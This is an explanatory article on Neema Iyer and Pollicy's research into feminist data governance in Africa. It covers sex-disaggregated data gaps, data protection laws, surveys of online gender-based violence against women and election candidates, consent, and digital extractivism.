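# Neema Iyer and Pollicy's research on feminist data governance in Africa

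## Neema Iyer, Pollicy and the ideas behind the research

Neema Iyer is an artist and technologist who founded Pollicy, a civic technology organisation based in Kampala, Uganda, and ran it until August 2023. Civic technology uses digital tools and data to improve dealings between citizens and governments. From about 2019, Pollicy also studied who collects and controls data about African women, what consent means in practice and who benefits. It started with a survey of women in five African cities and later wrote principles for governing data and AI. This work is about data governance, meaning the laws, institutions and practices that decide who may collect, hold, share and use data, and who is responsible for harm.

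### From public health to civic technology

Iyer grew up in Nigeria, the child of Tanzanian and Indian parents, and studied epidemiology and statistics at Emory University in the United States, as Gangji reported in *Driving Feminist Data For Change* (2021). According to Stanford CCSRE's *Neema Iyer*, a profile from her 2021 fellowship, she earned a master's degree in public health at Emory, then worked on large mobile and digital projects across Africa for TTC Mobile (previously Text to Change) and Viamo (previously VOTO Mobile). In an interview, Digital Earth's *Break the Digital Monoculture*, she recalled beginning to doubt whether text messages were a good way to reach people. She moved to interactive voice response, in which a phone system plays recorded messages and takes the caller's replies, because it left more room for local languages. Through that work she saw a wide gap in people's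 ability to use data and digital tools.

Iyer founded Pollicy in response, probably in 2017. She gave that year in *Reflecting on My Journey as Founder and Leader* (2023) and to Digital Earth. This Is Uganda's *Choose Your Own Fake News*, an article on one of Pollicy's early games, also gives 2017, but Pollicy (2026) gives 2016 in a short history of itself. The name joins "poll" and "policy". Iyer told the Mozilla Foundation that she started the organisation out of frustration with the government services she had known while growing up and living in several African countries.

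Pollicy's first projects followed from that frustration. This Is Uganda described Pollicy as a technology consulting firm whose ultimate goal was to digitally transform government services across the continent. In Create Your Kampala, one of Iyer's favourite projects, staff talked to communities around the city about public services, painted murals of the data with them, and brought residents and local officials together to discuss improvements. Pollicy also made podcasts and comic films. In *My conversation with Jerusha Govender* (2024), Iyer admitted that in the first few years Pollicy "probably looked like the organisation was all over the place". In 2019 it held its first DataFest, in Kampala, on the use of data in public and private decision-making.

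Pollicy gradually came to present itself as feminist, although Iyer says she has always been a feminist. She told Digital Earth that the reason for the change was practical, because cost, safety, schooling, skills and patriarchy kept women from using data and digital platforms as men did, and a service designed for everyone alike would fail many women. Early in the covid-19 pandemic, she told the Mozilla Foundation that the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade body, estimated the gender gap in mobile internet use in sub-Saharan Africa at 41%. Gangji reported another motive: Iyer had worked in Uganda's technology sector mostly under white, male founders from the West, and thought that people designing systems in Silicon Valley did not have African women in mind as users.

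Pollicy's research reached a turning point in 2019, when APC, the Association for Progressive Communications, accepted its proposal for the Feminist Internet Research Network, a project funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre. Iyer had known little about APC before. She later wrote that learning the feminist principles of the internet had reshaped Pollicy's perspectives. In 2020 she was still introducing Pollicy to the Mozilla Foundation as a civic technology organisation. APC now lists it as a "feminist collective", and World Benchmarking Alliance's *Pollicy* includes a description that combines the old aim of better government services with a feminist critique of the technology that delivers them. Gangji reported in 2021 that Pollicy's money came mostly from grants by technology organisations such as Facebook and Mozilla, so part of its income came from the industry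 it was learning to criticise.

### Missing data and weak protection

In 2013 the United Nations called for a "data revolution", in which governments, companies and charities would produce better statistics and use them to track progress. Officials often decide where to spend money based on what they count. In *Afrofeminist Data Futures*, Iyer, Chair and Achieng (2021) argued that this revolution was going wrong for African women because governments had collected too little data about them and the law gave them too little protection from anyone who did hold their data.

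Their evidence for the first problem came from *Bridging the Gap* (2019), a study by Open Data Watch and Data2X of 15 countries that together hold 60% of sub-Saharan Africa's population. The researchers listed 104 gender-relevant indicators, statistics that measure the welfare of women and girls or that show differences between women and men when split by sex. Most came from the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. They then searched international and national databases for each indicator in each country. On average, they found figures split by sex for 52% of the indicators. In international databases, another 22% had figures without that split and 26% had no figures; in national databases, the shares were 13% and 35%. Health had the best coverage, with figures split by sex for 73% of its indicators in international databases. The environment had almost none, although Iyer and her co-authors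 point out that women are often hit hardest by climate change.

The 52% figure is generous, because an indicator counted as available if a country had recorded it at any time between 2010 and 2018. The companion summary, Data2X's *Bridging the Gap* (2019), reports that two-thirds of the indicators in national databases were at least four years old. South Africa averaged 4.9 observations per indicator over the nine years and Ethiopia 1.1. Fourteen of the 15 countries relied heavily on household surveys with international sponsors, so foreign funders had a large part in deciding what was known about African women, and when. The gap is not unique to Africa. After Open Data Watch and Data2X extended the work to 25 countries in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean, Wahabzada's *Improving Gender Data to Advance Gender Equality* (2021) reported that 50% of indicators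 had sex-disaggregated data.

Iyer and colleagues counted 28 of 55 African states that had a data protection law in March 2021. Only 15 had set up a data protection authority, the independent public body that investigates breaches, hears complaints and enforces the law. Kenya, Uganda and Botswana were among those with a law but no authority. Without a regulator, the three authors argued, citizens hand over their data but cannot hold governments or companies accountable for what happens to it.

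Those numbers are now well out of date. The most recent university count, from April 2026, is *Data Governance Across Africa* by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi.

| Count | States with a data protection law | Authorities |
|---|---|---|
| Iyer and colleagues, March 2021 | 28 of 55 | 15 |
| CIPIT, April 2026 | 44 of 54 | 37 |

Other tallies differ slightly. Raji, Wilder and colleagues (2025), in *An assessment of the enforcement mechanisms in African data protection laws*, counted about 38 of 55 countries. The company Yellow Card counted 45 laws and 39 working authorities in a report covered by Akintaro (2026) in *Businesses face compliance surge as 45 African countries enact data laws*. The newest laws are those of Djibouti, The Gambia and Burundi, the last from January 2026, according to MyJoyOnline.

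In 2021 just over half of the states with a law had an authority to enforce it, and by 2026 more than four in five did. That addresses the simplest part of Pollicy's complaint, but counting laws and authorities cannot settle the rest. Iyer and colleagues also wrote that African regulators often lacked any structure to secure their independence from government, and that lawmakers tended to ignore how privacy harms affect women differently. In the Digital Earth interview, Iyer objected that the laws punish firms for breaches but do not help them comply. *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, by Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, still described progress as uneven in November 2026.

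### Three kinds of data

The 52% finding is about whether a figure exists, not whether the people who produced it asked the right person sensible questions. Iyer and colleagues therefore separated three terms that policy documents often conflate.

Sex-disaggregated data is data that researchers collect and present separately for men and women. Gender data also takes account of the norms and biases that shape what researchers ask, whom they ask and how. Feminist data is gender data that researchers collect and analyse using feminist methods, which means looking for the causes of unequal power and treating participants as experts on their own lives and co-producers of knowledge.

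A household survey can show how sex-disaggregated data, gender data and feminist data differ. As Iyer and colleagues note, national surveys of living standards typically describe the family as a unit, and so miss inequality inside it. If an interviewer records one income for a household of five, a comfortable total may hide a wife who has no money of her own. Recording each adult's earnings and sex produces sex-disaggregated data, which will show that the husband earns more, but not who decides how to spend the money, how many unpaid hours the wife works, or whether she would have answered differently with her husband out of the room. A team that designs its questions and interviews to address those problems produces gender data. To produce feminist data, the team would also involve the women it studies in deciding what the survey should find out, what the answers mean and how anyone may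 use them.

Official statisticians accept moving from the first kind to the second. In Devex's *15 African statisticians unite to advance gender data across the continent*, Babalwa Nyangintsimbi of Statistics South Africa warned that data collection may be biased when collectors ask the wrong questions or overlook the social and cultural conditions of women's lives. The third kind is more contentious because it changes who has authority over the study. Iyer and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback. Feminist organisations that gather their own data have mostly collected accounts of personal experience, and critics object that these accounts can't be generalised and that policymakers prefer statistics.

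### Afrofeminism, data feminism and data justice

Behind these definitions stand three bodies of theory, which Iyer and colleagues read together and adapted to their purpose.

The American scholars Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein developed data feminism, an approach to data and its limits that starts from direct experience, aims at action and draws on intersectional feminism. Intersectional feminism holds that racism, sexism, classism and other forms of discrimination work in combination. Two of data feminism's seven principles, examining power and challenging it, set its purpose, which is to find out who gains from a dataset and to act on the answer. The other five concern method. Elevating emotion and embodiment means taking seriously what people know from living in their own bodies, which tables of figures tend to leave out. Rethinking binaries and hierarchies means questioning, for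 example, a form with two boxes for sex. Considering context means reading figures together with the conditions that produced them, and making labour visible means crediting everyone whose work went into a dataset. Embracing pluralism means combining many perspectives to reach the fullest knowledge, with priority for local and Indigenous perspectives and those from lived experience. Iyer and colleagues built their research design on this last principle.

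Iyer and colleagues took the idea of data justice from Linnet Taylor, who defines it as fairness in how people are "made visible, represented and treated" because of the digital data they produce. They list its three pillars as "(in)visibility", "(dis)engagement with technology" and anti-discrimination. The brackets show that the first two pillars each cover a choice and its opposite. People may have good reasons both to be seen by officials and to stay out of sight, and a fair system would leave them free to take up a technology or refuse it. In their summary, Taylor objects that research on data has served the profit of companies and the surveillance of states, with little deliberate connection to social justice.

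They follow the Ugandan legal scholar Sylvia Tamale in defining Afrofeminism as feminist theory built from the varied experiences of African women. It treats patriarchy, colonialism and imperialism as linked and recovers the history of Black women's resistance to all forms of domination.

A researcher could apply data feminism or data justice unchanged to a hospital in Boston, but Afrofeminism ties them to Africa's colonial history. If a foreign company gathers data from phone users in an African country with no data protection law, a researcher can use Taylor's definition of data justice to test whether the company treats those users fairly, and D'Ignazio and Klein's principles to examine its power over them. An Afrofeminist researcher also has to explain why a foreign company owns the network in the first place. Iyer and colleagues attribute this to colonial rule, and they cite scholars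 who liken the rush for African data to the nineteenth-century partition of the continent. Pollicy soon broadened this idea into digital extractivism, its term for taking labour, data, minerals or money out of Africa through digital business in ways that continue colonial practice. Afrofeminist analysis also covers patriarchy, so it includes the relatives who police what a woman does online, whom a theory of corporate power alone would miss.

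Afrofeminism also changes who does the theorising. Iyer and her colleagues object that African women usually appear in debates on digital technology as a vulnerable target group, when they should have a say in what kind of internet access they get. These debates also rank computation above the personal accounts and indigenous knowledge that African feminists use in their work. This critique is the theory's most useful contribution, since it leads directly to a research method in which researchers ask the women and let them shape the questions. Iyer and her colleagues are less convincing where they follow Tamale in treating Africa's worldview as unlike any other, which is hard to reconcile with her own emphasis on the variety of African experience. The colonial explanation could also understate African governments' responsibility, though the three authors guard against this by quoting the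 Kenyan writer Nanjala Nyabola's charge that some governments have digitised to siphon data from citizens while keeping the state itself opaque.

### The paradox of exposure

Many African countries have no basic population estimates for LGBTQIA+ people or for some groups of forced migrants. Iyer and colleagues observe that this allows some governments to deny that these people exist, and a government that does so has no reason to budget for their clinics or protection. A member of a trans movement told the researchers that the group needed data "for our existence to be enumerated or counted or be accepted in society".

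The same data can do harm. A health ministry can use a register to confirm that trans people live in a district, but the police may also be able to use it to find them. D'Ignazio and Klein call this the paradox of exposure: being counted can bring a marginalised group recognition and services, but it can also expose the group to surveillance. The danger is greatest where the state that would provide the services also punishes the group. Women face this paradox too. Mobile phone data could reveal the circumstances of millions of individual women whom household surveys overlook, but it could also let a company, an official or a relative track one of them. Iyer and colleagues add that women and LGBTQIA+ people have to resist surveillance by family and community as well as by the state.

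Their answer is a right to privacy and "full control over personal data" for African women, which they describe as a form of data justice. That control would let women choose whether to be exposed, but it does not resolve the paradox. If people may decline to be counted, those with the most to fear often will. The count will then be too low, and a hostile government can cite it as proof that the group hardly exists.

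## 2019–2020: a survey of African women's lives online

Pollicy's first large research project, *Alternate Realities, Alternate Internets* (Iyer, Nyamwire and Nabulega, 2020), set out to measure online gender-based violence in five African countries and record how women dealt with it. Such violence is harm done through the internet or mobile phones because of someone's gender or sexual identity, such as stalking, sexual harassment or publishing private details. Few people had measured it in Africa. Uganda's 2016 national health survey, for example, found that 22% of women experienced domestic violence but had no figure for violence online. Global Voices' *Toward a cyberfeminist future* (2020) called Pollicy's study the first of its kind.

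Bonnita Nyamwire, Pollicy's research manager, and Sandra Nabulega, a junior researcher, worked with Iyer on Pollicy's project for APC's Feminist Internet Research Network, partly funded by Canada's International Development Research Centre. Internews, an international organisation that supports independent media, also contributed funding and worked with Pollicy to compare the five countries' laws. APC's *Feminist internet* dates the report to 18 August 2020.

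### How the researchers ran the survey

Enumerators interviewed 3,306 women face to face in Addis Ababa, Nairobi, Kampala, Dakar and Johannesburg. The women were aged 18 to 65, most were under 36, and all used the internet at least once a week. The researchers picked these cities because they had many internet users and the budget was limited. They used a convenience sample, meaning enumerators approached women who were easy to reach rather than drawing names at random.

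The team also held five focus groups of ten women each, and in-depth interviews with women who said they had experienced online violence. The report mentions five in-depth interviews, but it quotes five different interviewees from Ethiopia alone, so the team probably held about five in each country. The report is also inconsistent about the sample size. Its methods section gives 3,406 in words and 3,306 in figures, and its results section gives 3,306. The project's web page, Pollicy's *Alternate realities, alternate internets*, gives 3,406, and the press coverage uses 3,306.

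According to the web page, the team sought approval from ethics boards in the countries concerned. Enumerators explained the risks, obtained each woman's consent and wrote no names on the study materials. They told participants they did not have to share anything they wanted to keep private. The team put women who needed counselling in touch with local services.

### What the women reported

Of the 3,306 women surveyed, 28.2% (about 932) said they had experienced some form of online violence. The most common kinds were sexual harassment (36%), offensive name-calling (33.2%) and stalking (26.7%), which included repeated unwanted contact and publishing personal details. Most incidents (71.2%) happened on Facebook, compared with 27.4% on WhatsApp and 12.4% on Instagram. Women in Ethiopia also named Telegram, where abusers published their details in large groups and only the groups' administrators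 could remove the posts. One person was responsible in 57% of cases and several people in 23%.

Most women dealt with the abuse themselves. Some women gave more than one answer. The numbers in the last column are calculated from the percentages.

| Response | Share of affected women | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked or deleted the perpetrator | 66.4% | 619 |
| Ignored the perpetrator | 20.1% | 187 |
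| Deleted or deactivated own account | 14.5% | 135 |
| Reported the incident to the platform | 12.4% | 116 |
| Stopped using a digital service | 12.2% | 114 |

Only about one in eight affected women complained to the platform, so a company relying on complaints to measure the problem would have missed most of it. Iyer and her colleagues blamed the companies for neglecting African markets by employing few staff on the continent and having little capacity to moderate content in African languages.

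They have much less evidence on how the companies responded than on the abuse itself. Only 116 women reported an incident, an average of about 23 per country. In Senegal, the platform took down the offending content in up to 75% of reported cases, while 57% of cases in Uganda and 35% in South Africa remained unresolved. Even if 23 women in a country were a random sample, a 75% takedown rate would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to 88%. The authors say that the number in Senegal was very small, and 75% could mean as few as three out of four cases. These figures are not enough to show that Facebook treated Senegalese women better than Ugandan women.

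Far more women answered the questions about the law, roughly 660 per country if the five samples were of similar size. In Uganda, 95% of respondents knew of no law or policy that protected them from online violence, as did 86% in Senegal. Some who went to the police said officers laughed at them, insulted them or told them to come back if things got worse.

Uganda had a relevant law, the Computer Misuse Act of 2011, which bans cyber harassment and "offensive communication". The best-known person prosecuted under it was a woman, Stella Nyanzi, over Facebook posts about President Museveni. She spent 16 months in prison before the High Court overturned her convictions in early 2020. A member of the Ugandan focus group suspected that the law had worked in that case only because the posts targeted the president. Greater awareness of the law would do little for women if the police enforce it mainly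 on behalf of the powerful.

### The limits of the 28% figure

Iyer and colleagues state that their results do not apply to all women in the five countries. They left out rural women and women who seldom or never go online. Within the cities, victims may have been more or less willing than other women to talk to an enumerator, so the true rate could be lower or higher than 28.2%. The survey used a convenience sample, so the margin of error for a random sample of 3,306, about 1.5 percentage points, does not apply, and interviewing more women in the same way would not remove the bias. Iyer and colleagues add that the interviews and legal discussion lean towards Uganda, Kenya and Ethiopia because they were based there.

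Online violence had no universally accepted definition, and the team also struggled to express the idea in languages such as Amharic. One Ethiopian interviewee said she had not thought of her own case as gender-related online violence until the researcher described it that way. Asking women only whether they have experienced "online violence" misses cases like hers, and asking about specific acts would identify more of them. Definitions have since become more similar. *Measuring TFGBV Ethics Methods and Meaning* (Sardinha, 2026) presents the World Health Organization's working definition, which covers any act that technology helps someone to commit or makes worse.

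Women in the in-depth interviews also tended to play down the abuse or withhold details about the perpetrator, perhaps out of embarrassment. Recalling the abuse could distress both them and the researchers, although some women said talking was a relief. Better measurement would require more detailed questions, which could hurt the women who answered them.

Many later writers ignored these limits. The report's own conclusion rounded 28.2% up to "around 1 in 3". Daily Monitor's *One in three women harrased online* then reported that a third of Ugandan women had experienced such harassment, although the figure came from only five cities. Tarefa and Abdulai (2026), in *Technology-facilitated gender-based violence against women and girls in sub-Saharan Africa*, give 28% as the rate for the whole region. UN Women's *Digital violence in East and Southern Africa* (2025) correctly describes it as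 a share of the women interviewed, but credits APC and leaves out Pollicy.

The figure spread because there was little else to cite. Tarefa and Abdulai searched academic databases in late 2025 and found only 17 eligible studies for all of sub-Saharan Africa, mostly of university students. In 2020, a rough estimate from five cities was enough to show that the problem was common and that national surveys should cover it.

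### How abuse removes women from the data

The survey is also biased because it excluded women who had given up the internet altogether. The researchers found that abuse drives some women offline, but they interviewed only women who were online every week. The roughly 135 respondents who had deleted or deactivated an account were all still using the internet in some other way.

Suppose 1,000 women in a city go online every week and 300 of them suffer abuse. If 50 of those 300 then give up the internet, a later survey of the remaining 950 will find 250 abused women, or 26%, when the true rate was 30%. The undercount grows as the abuse gets worse, because more women leave. A platform could even record a fall in abuse because the women who were targeted had left.

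One Ethiopian interviewee left social media for about a year after an attack, and another withdrew from her university. Other women stay away from the start. The authors cite a 2019 GSMA finding that women without a mobile phone ranked safety and security third among their main reasons for not having one. *Ending digital violence is Africa's next chapter in equality* (Gumbonzvanda, 2025) reports that only 31% of women in Africa use the internet. Researchers would have to interview women who are offline to find out which of them abuse has kept or driven away.

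### Abuse of candidates in Uganda and Kenya

Pollicy next studied elections, with support from the National Democratic Institute, an American organisation that promotes democracy abroad. This time the researchers collected public comments from social media, so they did not depend on what women chose to tell an interviewer. For *Amplified Abuse* (Kakande, Achieng and colleagues, 2021), a team that included Iyer monitored 202 Facebook and Twitter accounts during Uganda's general election of January 2021. The accounts belonged to 76 women and 76 men standing for office, and to 50 other prominent people such as journalists and ministers.

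The team collected about 70,000 Facebook comments and 299,000 Twitter replies. Their software could classify tone only in English, and it marked many insults in Ugandan languages as neutral. The researchers therefore held a workshop with women's organisations to compile a list of abusive words, including ordinary words used maliciously. Assistants labelled half of the comments by hand, and the team used those labels to train a machine learning model to label the rest.

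Kakande, Nyamwire and colleagues (2023) used similar methods to study Kenya's August 2022 election in *Byte Bullies*, this time without Iyer as an author. They monitored 268 candidates' accounts. They also interviewed 29 women leaders, according to Pollicy's summary of the study, also titled *Byte Bullies* (2023). The table gives the share of candidates' accounts that received each kind of abuse.

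| Election and platform | Sexual violence: women | Sexual violence: men | Trolling: women | Trolling: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda 2021, both platforms | 18% | 8% | 50% | 41% |
| Kenya 2022, Facebook | 25.7% | 1.3% | 45.7% | 27.8% |
| Kenya 2022, Twitter | 43.1% | 1.5% | 62.8% | 60.3% |

Men also received a lot of abuse, and on Kenyan Twitter trolls targeted men almost as often as women. The large difference was that women received much more sexual abuse. The Kenyan percentages are consistent with only 18 women and one man on Facebook, and 22 women and one man on Twitter, but so wide a gap is unlikely to be chance. The Ugandan gap, about 14 women against six men, could more easily be chance. The Ugandan study counted any comment about a person's gender, sexual acts or anatomy as "sexual violence", so the category included crude sexist remarks as well as threats.

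The Ugandan study was hard to carry out because few women candidates were online. The researchers wanted 336 candidates but found only 152 with suitable accounts. To get enough women, they had to include candidates for mayor and local council, who attract less attention and probably less abuse. The government also shut down the internet for five days around the vote. In Rest of World's *New study suggests how harassment keeps women politicians offline in Uganda*, a Pollicy researcher wrote that women candidates were almost entirely absent from Twitter and suggested that abuse could be a reason.

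The Ugandan data cannot confirm that explanation. On Facebook, 68% of the women's accounts posted at least weekly, against 50% of the men's, so women had not abandoned social media in general. Kakande and colleagues also suggested illiteracy, language barriers and poor infrastructure as reasons for the low use of Twitter. But they found that the women who posted most received the most abuse, which gives a candidate a reason to post less. The Kenyan interviews are more direct evidence, because women politicians described deactivating their accounts or taking breaks from social media in response to abuse. Neither study covered private messages or closed groups, although the Kenyan women said much of the harassment took place in local WhatsApp and Facebook groups.

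### Newer figures

More recent surveys have found higher rates than 28%, but they do not show that online violence has increased. According to *Activists and lawyers call for urgent action to protect women* (2026), 49% of women in Uganda's national survey on violence reported online harassment. Gumbonzvanda says the survey's questions on this date from 2020, the year of Pollicy's report, so a rise over time is unlikely to explain the gap between the two studies, which surveyed different women and asked different questions.

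Paradigm Initiative's *Clicks That Hurt* (2025) reports a higher figure still, 67% across Cameroon, Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal, Zambia and Zimbabwe. The Nigerian digital rights group surveyed 276 people recruited through its own networks and partners. It was looking for people who had experienced or witnessed such abuse, so a high rate was almost certain. The summary also counts all 182 women and 93 men who answered as victims, and takes the larger number of women as evidence that women suffer more. The study is more useful on what happened after the abuse, with 38.8% saying they had received no meaningful support.

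In Tarefa and Abdulai's review, one study found that 23% of adolescents in part of Nairobi had been cyberbullied, and another found that 87.3% of Kenyan university students who dated online had experienced at least one form of digital abuse. Differences that large come mostly from whom researchers ask and what they count, and only repeated surveys with the same questions could show a trend. Governments have begun to collect such data. Gumbonzvanda reports that Zimbabwe included technology-facilitated violence in a national household survey for the first time in 2025.

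The abuse has since changed. Women candidates in Uganda's January 2026 election faced deepfakes and other AI-generated images, according to Global Voices' *Women politicians face tech-facilitated violence in Uganda’s 2026 elections* (2026). Pollicy's 2021 method, which searched the text of comments for abusive words, would miss a fake image without an insulting caption.

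## 2021: who holds data about African women, and who profits from it

Pollicy gathered its own data for its studies of online abuse. Companies, governments and aid agencies hold far more data about African women, and in 2021 Iyer turned to what they do with it. In January, Stanford University's Digital Civil Society Lab named her one of its 14 practitioner fellows for the year (Stanford PACS, *DCSL Names Practitioner Fellows 2021-22*, 2021). Her project was titled "Who runs the world? Data Governance in the African Context" (Stanford CCSRE). Pollicy published two reports on the subject that year. *Afrofeminist Data Futures*, by Iyer and colleagues, came out in March and examines what feminist groups need from data and why they struggle to get it. *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams* (Iyer, Achieng and colleagues, 2021) came out in June and describes how technology companies take data,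 labour and money out of Africa.

### What feminist groups told the researchers

For the March report, the researchers listed more than 120 feminist organisations in sub-Saharan Africa, using their own contacts and online searches. A board of five feminist groups, including Akina Mama wa Afrika and HOLAA!, advised them throughout and suggested people to interview. The team interviewed 20 people, then held four online focus groups, two in English and one each in French and Portuguese. The participants came from 20 countries. Pollicy's own summary, ICTworks' *The Afrofeminist Power Dynamics of Data Governance for African Women* (2021), puts the number of participants at over 40.

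That is about two people per country, and the researchers don't report how many participants raised each problem. The study can therefore show what kinds of difficulty exist but not which is most common. It also favoured groups with good internet connections. One participant said that being able to join an online discussion was itself a privilege.

Iyer and colleagues listed ten obstacles to using data and ten concerns about using it. The table sorts them under four headings that do not appear in the original.

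| | Obstacles | Concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Weak data skills; poor connectivity; outdated policies; figures not split by sex; long gaps between national surveys; gatekeeping | Platforms hiding users' posts without telling them ("shadowbanning") |
| Money | Few resources; low priority for feminist causes; donors' agendas | Preference for numbers over other evidence |
| Trust | Published figures that outsiders cannot check | Unethical collection by others; political manipulation; insecure storage; platforms' treatment of women of colour; women's safety online |
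| Consent | None listed | Distress from retelling trauma; consent of minors; men's control over who takes part |

The obstacles make one another worse. Large national surveys take place only every four or five years, and officials are slow to release the data. One group found it quicker to collect its own data than to ask the government. Another had collected data but left it unprocessed because nobody on staff knew how to analyse it. Language is also a barrier. A Tanzanian participant said that UN bodies never translate their data into Swahili, and an Angolan said that online searches on almost any subject brought up Brazilian sites.

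One focus group participant described a different problem, in which the data exists but its owner won't share it. Telecom companies ask customers whether they are a man or a woman when they register for a SIM card. But when feminist groups ask for figures on phone access by sex, the companies say they have none. The participant suspected that the companies had not put the answers in a spreadsheet, had not coded them properly, or were not interested.

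This is a stronger complaint than the one about missing government statistics, because the companies have already collected the data. They could publish a count of men and women in each district without naming any customer, which would largely avoid the paradox of exposure. The count would still be imperfect, because if a husband registers his wife's SIM card in his own name, the company's records will show a male customer.

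Participants also distrusted much of the data they could get. One said that national figures showed huge gains in access to education but did not track the children who dropped out. Iyer and colleagues add that police can report a fall in sexual assaults by making them harder to report. Feminist groups also have trouble protecting their own records. One group kept clients' names in locked cabinets, and another used WhatsApp and Facebook for sensitive work on public debt even though it believed someone was monitoring both. One participant said that funders often refuse to pay for digital security at feminist organisations, though they pay for it at organisations that work on governance.

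### The dispute over numbers

Donors ask feminist groups for large amounts of evidence, usually statistics. One interviewee objected that a feminist does not wait for a count, because a single death from unsafe abortion already matters. On this view, a group should not have to prove that many women are suffering before any of them gets help. Surveys also use money that small organisations could spend on shelter or counselling, and some participants thought governments should be producing these figures anyway. Iyer and colleagues add that short, project-based grants reward results that are quick to measure, while changes in the position of women take much longer.

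Donors can reasonably answer that, although one death is enough to show that unsafe abortion kills, a health ministry deciding where to put ten clinics needs to know where most of the deaths occur. Some participants wanted numbers for the same reason. One said that officials regularly rejected her group's information "because we have no evidence based on data". Pollicy's own survey of five cities got much of its influence from a single percentage.

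Iyer and colleagues recommend combining statistics with stories, case studies and archives of feminist groups' social media pages, and they want funders to treat those as evidence too. That is sensible if each kind of evidence is used for the questions it can answer. For instance, interviews can explain why women don't report an assault, but measuring whether reporting has improved requires a count. The fairest part of the complaint is about funding, since a donor that requires a survey should pay for it on top of the group's other work.

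### Why better consent forms are not enough

Many participants worried that the organisations supplying their data had ignored feminist principles, including ongoing consent, which requires researchers to ask again when the purpose changes. For example, a woman who lets a clinic record her pregnancy has not agreed to let an advertiser know about it.

Consent is even harder when the law or the family gives the decision to someone else. The age at which a child can join an online service without a guardian's agreement ranges from 13 to 18, depending on the country and platform. A girl who wants contraceptives may need permission from a parent who forbids her to have sex at all. Researchers who require a guardian's consent will exclude the girls who most need the service, but those who don't may break the law or put a girl at risk. Iyer and colleagues describe this dilemma but do not resolve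 it.

Adult women can face the same barrier. A participant who had worked on female genital mutilation in rural communities said that women needed men's permission to join a focus group. The women who came may have consented freely, but the researchers never heard from those whose husbands refused, so the participant thought such data was usually unrepresentative. No consent form could correct this, because the excluded women never see it.

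It also would not help a woman who has no real choice. Chenai Chair, a co-author of the March report, later studied what participants called "forced consent". In *Where My Data At?*, Chair and Mhaka (2022) surveyed 64 African feminists and asked ten others, from Malawi, South Africa, Zambia and Zimbabwe, to keep diaries of a day online and search for their own personal data. The participants found it hard to control what companies and websites knew about them, and some found articles that used their names without permission. The group was small and already cared about the subject, so the findings show how informed users experience consent and can't be generalized to most African women.

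Iyer and colleagues draw on a 2018 interview with the American philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who argued that technologists should do more than rewrite unreadable terms or adjust consent buttons. They should also ask whether the flow of data shares burdens and benefits fairly and respects the values of the setting it came from, such as health or democracy. By that test, a clinic could pass a patient's record to a specialist for her care but not sell it to an insurer, even if she ticked a consent box. This argument is hard to reconcile with Iyer and colleagues' call for women to have "full control" over their data. If women often can't refuse, the law also has to forbid some uses even when they have consented.

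### Data centres and collaboratives

The March report proposes two kinds of institution. The first is a data collaborative, in which feminist groups doing similar work would pool their data, agree on common indicators and set their own ethical rules. A small organisation could then use evidence that it could not afford to collect. One interviewee complained that groups were using the same tools to offer the same services and still not sharing information. The second is an independent data centre, set up by the government, that would belong to no party and answer to citizens. Its data would be open, easy to use and detailed enough for outsiders to verify and replicate. In ICTworks, Pollicy cited the Humanitarian Data Exchange, which aid agencies use to share data in emergencies, as a model.

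Both proposals address real complaints, but Iyer and colleagues give few details of how either would work. They want governments to create the data centres, although their participants accuse governments of manipulating statistics. They also want the data to be open, which is safe for district totals but dangerous for the records of a trans clinic. A collaborative would put sensitive files in one place, so a single breach could expose the clients of every member. It would need strict rules on access and a paid security team, which most of these groups lack.

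### Digital extractivism

In a June report, Iyer and colleagues traced digital extractivism to colonial practices of "value grabbing and wealth accumulation" and named nine forms of it: digital labour, illicit financial flows, data extraction, natural resource mining, infrastructure monopolies, digital lending, funding structures that favour foreign founders, beta testing on vulnerable people, and platform governance. The report covers Africans in general, with little about women in particular.

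Pollicy's *Automated Imperialism, Expansionist Dreams (Digital Extractivism)* draws on academic literature, opinion pieces, blog posts and interviews with experts. Iyer told Digital Earth that sources were hard to find and that some came from "questionable companies", which had more money for research than universities did. The report puts Africa's annual losses from tax avoidance at $50–80 billion, more than the continent receives in aid, and Iyer has repeated the comparison in interviews. But that total covers the whole economy, including mining and oil, so it doesn't measure what digital companies take. The three cases below are more specific.

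Facebook's Free Basics app gives people free access to a limited set of websites through agreements with mobile operators. By July 2019 it was running in 28 African countries. Iyer and colleagues explain that the traffic passes through Facebook's own servers, so the company can also learn what people do on other sites. Facebook decides which sites are free, and many new users come to think of Facebook as the internet. Someone who can't afford a data bundle has no cheaper way to get online, so she gives the company information about herself by using the app. Iyer and colleagues do not show how much Facebook earned from this data, or weigh it against the value of free access to health information and job listings.

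A borrower who installs a digital lending app lets it read her contacts, call records, text messages and location. The lender's software uses this data to predict whether she will repay, and she gets the money almost immediately, without collateral. If she falls behind, the lender may shame her by phoning her relatives and friends, who never agreed to give it their numbers. Some lenders also make loans without checking whether borrowers can afford them, to train the software on who defaults.

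The report gives interest rates of 365% to 876% for apps owned by Opera, a company based in Norway. If those are simple annual rates, the interest on a 30-day loan of 1,000 Kenyan shillings would be 300 to 720 shillings. The figures come from Hindenburg Research, a short seller, which had a reason to make Opera look bad because short sellers profit when a company's share price falls. A study by CIPIT, the Nairobi research centre, is better evidence on the use of data. It found that none of seven major lending apps complied with Kenya's data protection law.

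**Biometric tests on refugees.** In Ethiopia, the UN refugee agency registered refugees by scanning their irises and denied aid to those who refused. The report relies on research by The Engine Room, a non-profit, which found that some refugees thought the scans were checks for disease. Others feared that officials would pass their data to the governments they had fled, although Ethiopian law forbade it. An error in the system could cut a family off from food. The companies supplying the equipment gained data, publicity and a chance to try out their products. This is the clearest of the three cases, because people who must choose between a scan and food are not giving meaningful consent. However, a UN agency and a host government made the rules, so they share the blame with the technology companies.

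### Testing the colonial comparison

Colonial governments built railways and ports to carry raw materials to Europe, with little thought for linking African communities to one another. Iyer and colleagues argue that foreign companies now build digital networks with similar priorities. The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* lists half a dozen recent books that also describe digital business in terms of empire or colonialism.

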